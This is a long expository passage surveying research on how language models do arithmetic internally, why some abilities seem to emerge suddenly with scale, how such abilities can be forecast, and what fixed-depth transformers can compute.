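When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to calculate them. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates. However, the tracing gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,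 and it captures only part of the computation, so it can't rule out that the model also carries the 1 elsewhere in the network.

The feature for a 6 plus a 9 was also active in texts without any written sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore reuses the table entry in very different contexts, which a list of memorised sums would not explain.

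### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, found similar reuse when Llama-3.1-8B answered calendar questions such as "what is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months on a circle, so Llama could instead have moved halfway round it from August to February.

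The researchers showed this by locating a small part of the residual stream that holds the result and copying its contents between calendar questions and ordinary sums, a method called interchange intervention. When they copied from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Copying into sums produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both correspond to September.

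Many of the model's mistakes occur after the addition. To find the month twenty months after October, the tenth month, one adds 10 and 20 to get 30, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 12, so the answer is June. The model gets questions like this wrong, but activity copied from months questions it had answered incorrectly still produced the correct sum in 63% of swaps. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% when sums went up to 96. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the later layers turn a sum into a month.

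Addition in layer 18 depends mostly on 28 of its MLP neurons, about 0.2% of the total. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Turning off all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while turning off all the remaining neurons in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%. Turning off just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, as expected if the circles with short periods separate numbers that those with long periods place close together.

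The researchers could also change the predicted month by changing the positions on the circles directly, but they had to make the circles about ten times their usual size. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the study for general readers, calls the explanation compelling but incomplete. The swaps are better evidence because they use activity the model itself produced.

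### Do the accounts conflict?

| Study | Models | Main unit of description |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Neurons with partial rules |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Positions on a helix |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features of a substitute network |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Circles, and the neurons that write to them |

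Partial rules and circles can describe the same neuron. Suppose that the residual stream holds a sum $s$ on a circle of period 10, and that one neuron computes

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}\right)-0.9\right).$$

The cosine is 1 if $s$ ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active only on sums that end in 5. If we change the period to 100, the 5 to 95 and the 0.9 to 0.95, the neuron is active on sums from 90 to 100 and from 190 to 200. Individually, the first neuron follows a last-digit rule and the second a range rule, like those Nikankin and colleagues describe. They also resemble the two paths in Claude, since short periods encode the last digit and long periods encode the approximate size.

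The neurons in Llama-3.1-8B support this reading, since each of the 28 writes to a circle with the same period as its own activity. Nikankin and colleagues needed far more, 200 per layer, but they selected neurons differently, counting all those that strongly affect the answer, including later ones that turn a finished sum into scores for particular numbers.

The studies of addition mostly describe one kind of computation at different levels. They still disagree about whether the rules combine in any order, as Nikankin and colleagues argue, or whether the network first forms a sum and then converts it into an answer. The calendar experiments favour the view that the sum comes first, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. It would be hard to explain how a copied 14 becomes "February" if each neuron only raised the scores of likely numbers.

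The calendar study also found part of what Kantamneni and Tegmark could not. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies its two inputs, and the trigonometric identities need such products. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one input that responded to the first number and another that responded to the second. But on ordinary addition, both inputs of every neuron responded to both numbers, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the identities there.

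Addition in Llama-3.1-8B looks more like an algorithm with limited precision than a set of unrelated rules. Other operations may work differently. In Llama3-8B, about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, and the helix described multiplication and division less well than addition. The partial rules are still the more complete description of multiplication and division.

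### Carrying from left to right

The Llama, Pythia and GPT-J models in these studies represent each tested answer as a single token. Many other models write one digit at a time from left to right, which makes addition awkward because carries move from right to left. In 147 + 255, the ones add up to 12, so 1 carries to the tens. The tens then add up to 10, so 1 carries to the hundreds, and the answer is 402. A model that writes digit by digit has to produce the 4 first, but that digit would be 3 without the carry from the ones.

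*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that, when adding two numbers, models look only one column ahead to predict a carry. If the digits in the next column add up to 8 or less, they can't produce a carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, they must. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further to the right, so a model that looks only one column ahead has to guess.

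The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which all write numbers one digit at a time. The models usually got the first digit right when one column was enough to determine it. They did much worse on sums such as 246 + 155 and 256 + 142, where the tens digits add up to 9. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to identify the last digit of the answer from the activity of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B as the models wrote the first digit. The classifiers were right less than 24% of the time.

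Baeumel and colleagues calculate that one-column lookahead should get 97.4% of first digits right, but this treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs one time in ten, so guessing half of those cases correctly gives 95%. Always guessing no carry in those cases gives 95.5%, because the ones digits produce a carry only 45% of the time. Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2% and Mistral-7B 94.0%, but Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, so it must get some information from columns further to the right.

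Adding more numbers makes lookahead less reliable because the carries can be larger. With four numbers, the carry from the column on the right can be as large as 3, so a column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the next carry uncertain. With random digits, this happens in three columns in ten, compared with one in ten for two numbers. The models' accuracy on the first digit also fell as they had more numbers to add.

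### A carry with noise

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation in which the model has an approximate carry instead of a fixed view of one column. They studied Qwen3-4B, which also writes single digits, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. If $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ the sum two columns to the right and so on, they define the carry potential as

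$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

The true carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$. Wen and colleagues propose that the network estimates $\Phi$ with a small random error and then rounds down. If so, mistakes should be common where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number and rare elsewhere, and a wrong carry should usually be off by one. The observed mistakes fitted this pattern well, with a typical error of about 0.05 in the estimate of $\Phi$.

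This account predicts trouble with many of the same sums as one-column lookahead. The table applies both to the first digit of a three-digit answer, borrowing the 0.05 from the longer sums:

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | $\Phi$ | Chance of error, lookahead | Chance of error, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1.40 | 0% | about 0% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 256 + 142 | 9 | 0.98 | 50% | 34% |
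| 150 + 240 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |

Sums like 150 + 240 would therefore be a good test of which account is right. The noisy carry account is also consistent with Gemma-2-9B's high score, since a model with less noise would make fewer mistakes.

Wen and colleagues tested their explanation by recalculating Qwen's digits from its internal activity. They trained one classifier to identify the column sum and another to estimate the carry. Combining the two gave the correct digit 86.7% of the time, about the same as the model's own 86.3%. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the column sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry is the main source of error. The model also fails to use some of the information in its internal activity, since accuracy rose to 89.6% when the researchers replaced its digit only where it clearly disagreed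 with both classifiers' outputs. They concentrated on the final layer, so they did not find which parts of the network estimate the carry.

### Multiplication

Carries can be much larger in multiplication than in addition. In a sum of three numbers, the carry is never more than 2. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains two products, each equal to 81, and a carry of 8 from the ones column. The total is 170, so 17 is carried to the hundreds column.

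In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The best model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right. Products without carries were easier, but the errors did not cluster near integer values of the carry potential. For Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy-carry formula fitted the error rates on two-digit products worse than a constant.

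Of Qwen3.5-2B's 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. The share was about 69% for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 68% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B were at chance level. In the highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one instead.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models track a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value. That would fit a network that represents numbers with several periods, some more precisely than others. But they examined only the models' answers. The other two model families did not show this pattern, possibly because they use a different method or because their accuracy was under 30%.

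A small transformer can learn to compute carries in multiplication when the digits are separated by spaces. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained transformers with 4.8 million weights from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. Three networks trained with spaces, each from a different random start, got 89%, 80% and 78% of new problems completely right. The only network trained without spaces got 1%.

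The network predicts each digit of the answer from the space just before it. Without spaces, it would have to predict from the position that holds the previous digit, so the spaces give it a position free for the carry. Satariyan and colleagues found that the activity at these spaces formed rings, and that where the activity fell on a ring corresponded to the size of the carry, which could be as large as 30.

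They also checked that the network uses this information. For one middle digit, they paired problems with nearly the same column sum but different carries, 10 in one and 5 in the other. Copying the activity at one space from the second problem into the first changed the digit as predicted in up to 84% of cases. Because the column sums nearly matched, this test can't show whether the network stores the carry itself or the total of column sum and carry. The network must have computed the carry in either case, so this is the clearest example here of a network explicitly using one.

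The result doesn't contradict the findings on pretrained models, because this network trained only on multiplication and the researchers included unusually many problems with long series of carries. It is unclear whether the spaces help by giving the carry its own position or by giving the network more positions at which to compute.

Even with spaces, the network was less accurate than one that writes out its working. Satariyan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to do this, and it reached 100% accuracy within 13,000 training steps. Commercial models can also write out their working, and Bolton and colleagues note that these models often use a tool for larger calculations. The error rates of models that answer directly are therefore a poor guide to how often a commercial assistant makes arithmetic errors.

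## Why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities appear abruptly while a single model trains, as when induction heads form or a network groks. Others seem to appear abruptly when researchers compare finished models of different sizes. The two are easy to confuse because each point in a graph of model sizes is the end of a separate training run. If only the larger models train far enough to reach a sudden change, the graph will show a jump between sizes. The graph can also show a jump when no network changed suddenly, because of how researchers score the answers or because some runs succeed by chance.

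### How scoring can create a jump

One of Wei and colleagues' main examples was an arithmetic test that combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA models, the rise came only at 68 billion, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. By contrast, overall test loss falls smoothly as models grow, according to Ganguli and colleagues (2022), as described in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

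Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule can turn smooth improvement into a jump. Suppose that an answer has ten digits, that a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and that errors in different digits are independent. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$, and it makes $10(1-p)$ wrong digits per answer on average:

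| Probability that a digit is right | Wrong digits per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

If $p$ rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score under exact matching rises from about 11% to 60%. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 adds only half a percentage point. A small test may not detect even that gain, because a model with $p = 0.5$ has a 90% chance of getting no answer right in 100 problems and so appearing unable to add at all.

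Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact matching, which credits only fully correct answers, performance jumped as model size increased. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed gradual improvement. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact matching.

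Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too. Suppose the probability a model gives to the right answer on a two-option question rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The mark changes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20 (lower is better). If many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, accuracy jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. They also found that over 92% of the jumps Wei had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, occurred under either exact matching or multiple-choice marking.

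The same reasoning applies to the three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% that Krakauer and colleagues quote for three increasingly large models. Taking cube roots gives accuracies per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The improvement is still large, but it no longer looks like a threshold. The calculation is approximate because carries make errors in neighbouring digits depend on each other.

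Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because it didn't let them predict the size at which accuracy would rise. The jump under exact matching also matters for some purposes. A sum with one wrong digit is usually useless, so a rise from 11% to 60% is a large practical change even if $p$ rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities came from the analysis, not that language models can never have them.

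### Jumps that finer scoring does not remove

Some jumps remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found a jump in the probability of the right answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

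These results don't directly contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who used different tasks and models. Four GPT-3 models are also too few to tell a smooth curve from one with a bend in it. Copies of a model saved at many points in training give a much more detailed curve.

Plotting ability against pretraining loss also lets us compare models that differ in size and training time. Snell and colleagues found that models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters had similar accuracy at the same pretraining loss. A model can therefore pass the threshold by being larger or training for longer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a definition in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

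*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces, jump at the same time within a single training run. These results concern changes over training time, so they don't settle why larger models outperform smaller ones.

### Progress before the loss moves

A network can also make progress that does not show up in any score of its outputs. Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), using a task called sparse parity. The network receives a string of random bits and must output whether the number of ones at a few fixed positions is odd or even. It has to learn from examples which positions matter.

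Suppose that the answer depends on the bits at positions 2, 5 and 9. A network that uses only positions 2 and 5 can do no better than chance, because the bit at position 9 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and reverses the answer whenever it is 1. Finding two of the three positions therefore does not improve performance, even on a continuous measure such as loss.

In the experiments, performance improved abruptly after a long flat stretch. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that training gradually strengthens the right solution from the start, but this progress does not appear in the loss or the error rate. This rules out the possibility that training finds the three relevant positions among the 50 bits by chance, from 19,600 possible sets.

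Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for hidden progress in transformers that learned longer procedures. They trained separate networks on ten tasks:

- adding and multiplying binary numbers;
- finding the majority of several majorities;
- finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum;
- choosing activities from a timetable;
- five problems on graphs (networks of points and links), such as finding the shortest path.

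Researchers trained 18,544 networks with widely varying amounts of compute, and for each amount they kept the network with the lowest loss. No network saw its training data more than once, so none could first memorise a fixed set of examples and later generalise, as networks do in grokking. In six tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly as compute increased, then dropped steeply. Loss is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring cannot explain the drop. Loss also dropped abruptly within individual training runs.

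To find out what the networks had learned before the drop, Naidu and colleagues looked for intermediate values that a textbook algorithm would compute, such as the carry into the next column in binary addition. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read this carry from the residual stream, using 10,000 examples that the network had not trained on. They compared the result with that of a probe on a network with random weights.

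The probes could read the carry, especially in early columns, before the network's loss on addition began to fall. The researchers call such values quiet features. In breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of their distance from a starting point, the list of points waiting to be visited was also readable early. Other values became readable only when the loss fell. When the task was to find the stretch of numbers with the largest sum, a probe could tell early whether the previous number was negative, but it could not read the largest sum of any stretch ending at the current number until the loss fell.

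Binary addition resembles sparse parity because each bit of the answer is 1 when the two input bits in its column and the incoming carry contain an odd number of ones. A network that has the carry but not both input bits can't predict the answer bit, so computing the carry alone doesn't reduce the loss. Naidu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their tasks in general, in which the loss hardly falls until the network has all the parts it needs.

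A readable value need not be one that the network uses. Naidu and colleagues therefore removed quiet features from networks that had learned the tasks. If $x$ is the residual stream and the probe computes $w^{\top}x + b$, they replaced $x$ with

$$x^{*} = x - \frac{w^{\top}x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w.$$

This is the smallest change that leaves the probe undecided between 0 and 1. The version of the study published in 2026 compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing a random direction:

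| Feature removed in addition | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | −41.2 points | −50.4 points | −75.1 points |
| Next bit of the first number | 0.0 points | −92.7 points | −6.4 points |

The carry matters at every length. The next bit of the first number matters a lot at 32 bits but not at all at 16, even though a probe could read it at both lengths. Removing the list of points waiting to be visited in breadth-first search lowered accuracy by 43.6 points, while removing the sign of the previous number in the largest-sum task lowered it by only 4.1 points.

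The ablations show that the trained networks use some of these values, but they do not fully explain how the values contributed to the drop. Many quiet features became harder to read after the drop, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have begun to represent them differently. The trained networks may therefore not use the early versions of these features.

### The role of chance

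Most graphs of ability against model size show one training run per size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. In one task, 200 networks of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with markers to help them align the columns and the answer written backwards. The researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

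At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly failed. As size increased, the proportion of successful networks rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network per size would probably see a jump, although some seeds produced nearly smooth curves and others sharp ones.

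A made-up example shows how easily a threshold can appear. Suppose a model's probability of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. If many laboratories each train one model per size, about 57% of them will see a single clean jump from failure to success, though not all at the same size. Another 41% will see the ability appear and then disappear at a larger size.

Zhao and colleagues found a related reversal when they trained networks to count from one number to another. As they widened networks of a fixed depth, average accuracy on long sequences first fell and then rose. Accuracy among successful networks rose throughout, so the average dipped because a smaller share of networks succeeded.

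The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of each answer, averaged over the test, so exact matching did not create them. Chance in training can therefore produce large differences between networks with the same size and training data, much as different initial weights led to two kinds of sorting network.

In the addition task, successful networks appeared suddenly once there were at least three layers or at least two attention heads per layer. In the counting task, one-layer networks of every width were almost perfect at the training length but never handled longer sequences. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the task requires a minimum capacity. Most networks began to succeed only above the minimum size, so the jump in a typical graph appears at a larger size than the task requires.

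Pretraining large models hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and output weights to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's results again split into two groups. Some copies scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored 25%, the level of random guessing, or more. The larger model consistently scored around 25% or higher. The smaller model's results also split when the researchers measured loss. The split mostly reflects whether a model learned the multiple-choice format, so it is weak evidence about the role of chance in learning the subjects themselves.

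In a grammar experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler one, "move the first auxiliary verb". The two rules give different results only for sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the simpler rule moves "doesn't" instead of "does". Most three-layer networks applied the correct rule about 70% of the time. Six-layer networks were more consistent, with most applying it every time and some never applying it.

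### Telling the explanations apart

Three kinds of test help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Finer scoring of the same answers | Many seeds at one size | Probes before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Shows steady improvement | Gives similar results | No specific prediction |
| Hidden progress | Still shows a jump | No specific prediction | Find parts of the procedure |
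| Chance | Still shows two clusters | Gives successes and failures, in proportions that change gradually with size | No specific prediction |
| Minimum capacity | Still shows failure below some size | Gives only failures below that size | No specific prediction |

More than one explanation can apply to the same jump. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, networks below a minimum capacity cannot succeed, and chance determines which larger networks do. Hidden progress might also cause a sudden improvement in a network's accuracy on individual digits, and scoring only exact matches would then make the change look even sharper.

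The evidence that the scoring rule creates the apparent jump is strongest for GPT-3's arithmetic, where finer scoring of the same outputs removed it. The evidence is weaker for MMLU, where at least two groups still saw a threshold. There is direct evidence of hidden progress in small networks, but researchers found it by looking for the steps of known algorithms. Chance could also have contributed to the drops that Naidu and colleagues saw as compute increased. They kept the best of many networks for each amount of compute, so a drop may mark the point at which at least one network succeeded. This selection does not affect the drops within single runs.

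When a large language model has been trained only once, researchers usually cannot tell whether it gained an ability by chance or because it reached a size threshold. Repeating the training run would answer this but cost too much.

### Forecasting the next ability

If a jump comes from exact-match scoring, it is fairly easy to forecast. Researchers can measure per-digit accuracy in smaller models, extrapolate it to the larger model and convert the result into a score for whole answers. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures for this purpose, or very large tests if the score has to be all-or-nothing. The method doesn't work when every available model performs at chance even under a continuous measure.

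Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to predict when an ability will appear. When they trained weak models further on examples of a task, the ability appeared at a higher pretraining loss, and so in less capable models, than it did with prompting alone. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They measured how this threshold shifts to a lower loss as the number of examples shrinks, and could then estimate the threshold for a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt.

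They described accuracy as flat down to some loss $E$, then rising in a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max(E-L,\,0)+B.$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score at chance and $A$ is the slope. They found that $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$ roughly as

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C,$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ come from fitting the formula to the fine-tuned models. Setting $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt gives the forecast.

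To test the method, they fitted it to saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model, with 3 billion parameters. They then compared the forecasts with the performance of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, in units of loss. The researchers then left out the more capable copies to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Test | How far ahead, in training compute |
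|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

By comparison, OpenAI had made forecasts up to 1,000 times ahead for tasks on which models already performed above chance.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS test. The method predicted that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. That increase in size lowers loss by only about 0.15, so at that scale even an error of 0.1 in loss could mean a large error in the predicted model size.

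The method requires a named task and several hundred examples of it, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that further pretraining would have brought about, or bring out an ability the model already has.

The forecasts are also uncertain because results vary between seeds. They used saved copies from one training run of the 3-billion-parameter model, so their error ranges don't show how much the threshold would move if the run were repeated with a different seed. If a task behaves like the long additions of Zhao and colleagues, a forecast for the next model can at best estimate the probability that the model will succeed and how well it will do if it succeeds.

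## What one pass can compute, and what written steps add

A larger model or a luckier training run can fix many failures. But on some tasks, a transformer that answers in a single pass probably has to fail once the input is long enough, whatever its weights, because its number of layers is fixed. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so information can go through at most 96 rounds of attention and MLP, whether the prompt has ten tokens or two thousand. A longer prompt adds positions that the network processes in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps.

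### Five objects and a fixed number of layers

Suppose that five objects start in the order ABCDE and that a text then lists swaps:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 and 5 | BECDA |
| 1 and 3 | CEBDA |
| 4 and 5 | CEBAD |

This is an example of state tracking. The current order is the state, and each state depends on the one before it:

$$s_t = \delta(s_{t-1}, a_t),$$

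where $a_t$ is the $t$-th swap and $\delta$ is the rule for applying it. A network that applied one swap per layer would run out of layers on a long enough list. That doesn't prove the task impossible, because another method might need fewer successive steps.

To rule out every method a transformer could use to solve a problem in one pass, theorists compare transformers with circuits made of simple gates. The complexity class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Besides "and", "or" and "not" gates, the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Like an attention head, a majority gate can combine information from every position at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*,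 a 2026 overview, notes that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC0.

Tracking five objects is probably outside TC0. In 1986, David Barrington proved that it is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1, whose circuits may have a depth that grows with the logarithm of $n$. If fixed-depth circuits could track the five objects, they could solve everything in NC1. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, derive the limit for transformers. No single design can track the five objects at every length under these conditions:

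- the number of layers does not grow with the input;
- the network's numbers have at most about $\log n$ bits;
- the width of the layers grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$;
- TC0 and NC1 are different classes.

Most theorists believe the last condition, but nobody has proved it. The condition on precision is fairly generous, since $\log_2 n$ is only about 20 for a million tokens. The limit also does not rule out success at any particular length. A network with enough layers can track 100 swaps perfectly, and every real model has a maximum input length.

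The task is easier with three objects because every rearrangement is a rotation, with or without a reversal. A network can first count the reversals up to each point to determine whether each rotation goes forwards or backwards, and then add up the rotations. This takes two rounds of counting, however many rearrangements there are. Rearrangements of five objects can't be broken down into counting steps like this.

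Much of the state tracking in ordinary text is easier still. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state-tracking tasks into four classes. In the easiest, a value never changes once set, so the model only has to look it up. In the next, an update such as "x is now 7" can overwrite a value, but the new value does not depend on the old one. The third class allows limited interaction between variables, and the fourth allows any finite system, including the five objects.

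### Programs that a transformer can run

To show that a transformer *can* do a task, one can write a program in which every instruction corresponds to something a transformer does. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a language for this purpose, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions, and has two main kinds of operation:

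- An elementwise operation changes each position separately, as an MLP layer does.
- A select operation marks which positions each position reads from, and an aggregate operation averages the values found there. Together they correspond to an attention head.

The language has no loops that repeat for as long as the input requires, because a transformer can't repeat its layers in that way.

This program, a simplified form of one by Weiss and colleagues, sorts a list of different numbers:

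```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
place   = selector_width(smaller)
output  = aggregate(select(place, indices, ==), tokens)
```

The first line makes each number select all the smaller ones. The second counts them, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, starting from 0. The third moves each number to its place. For the list 8, 3, 5:

| Number | Smaller numbers in the list | Place |
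|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| 3 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |

The output is 3, 5, 8. Attention computes averages, so the counting in the second line needs a trick. Suppose the input begins with a start marker that every number also selects. If the marker has the value 1 and everything else has 0, a number that selects $k$ others receives the average $1/(k+1)$. An MLP layer can convert this to $k$. For the 8, the average is 1/3, so $k$ is 2.

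The program sorts differently from the models that search for the next larger number. Those models write one number at a time, whereas Weiss and colleagues studied encoders, which produce the whole output at once and let every position read from every other.

Weiss and colleagues calculated how many layers and heads each of their programs needs, then trained transformers of that size on eight tasks. The best networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth. With one layer fewer, average accuracy on reversing a list fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. One-layer networks could still sort lists, with 99.0% accuracy. They attended fairly evenly to the whole list, and Weiss and colleagues conclude that the networks counted how often each possible token occurred and built the sorted list from those counts. A program therefore gives an upper limit on the size required, and a trained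 network may use a different method.

*Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiled weights prove that a transformer can implement the program, but a network trained from random weights may never reach them.

### Shortcuts through a long sequence

A network can track the five objects much faster by combining swaps than by applying them one at a time. The first two swaps together turn ABCDE into BECDA, and the last two together turn ABCDE into CBAED. The network can work out both rearrangements at the same time, because the effect of the last two swaps doesn't depend on the order the first two produce. It then applies the second rearrangement to the result of the first, which gives CEBAD, as before.

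Each additional layer doubles the number of swaps that a rearrangement covers. Seven layers are enough for 100 swaps, because $2^7 = 128$, and 20 are enough for a million. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than the sequence has steps. They proved that every system with a finite number of states has a shortcut with layers of moderate width, whose depth grows as $\log n$ for a sequence of $n$ steps. This is consistent with the limit on five objects, because the number of layers still has to grow with the length of the input, though very slowly.

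Liu and colleagues proved that many systems have shortcuts of fixed depth. Their proof uses a theorem from algebra that breaks such systems down into counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. For example, one layer can decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Attention finds the share of ones, and the MLP layer works out whether the count is odd. A network can also track a walker who moves left or right in a corridor but stops at the walls, by finding the last time the walker touched a wall and counting the moves since then.

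To test whether transformers learn shortcuts in training, Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every system, including the five-object task, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The networks couldn't have memorised the answers, because they were trained on at most a million sequences, of the $10^{100}$ possible for a task with ten possible inputs. Harder systems needed more layers, as the theory predicts. In one network trained on the corridor, some attention heads picked out the last contact with a wall. But training was unstable, and some networks got worse as it continued.

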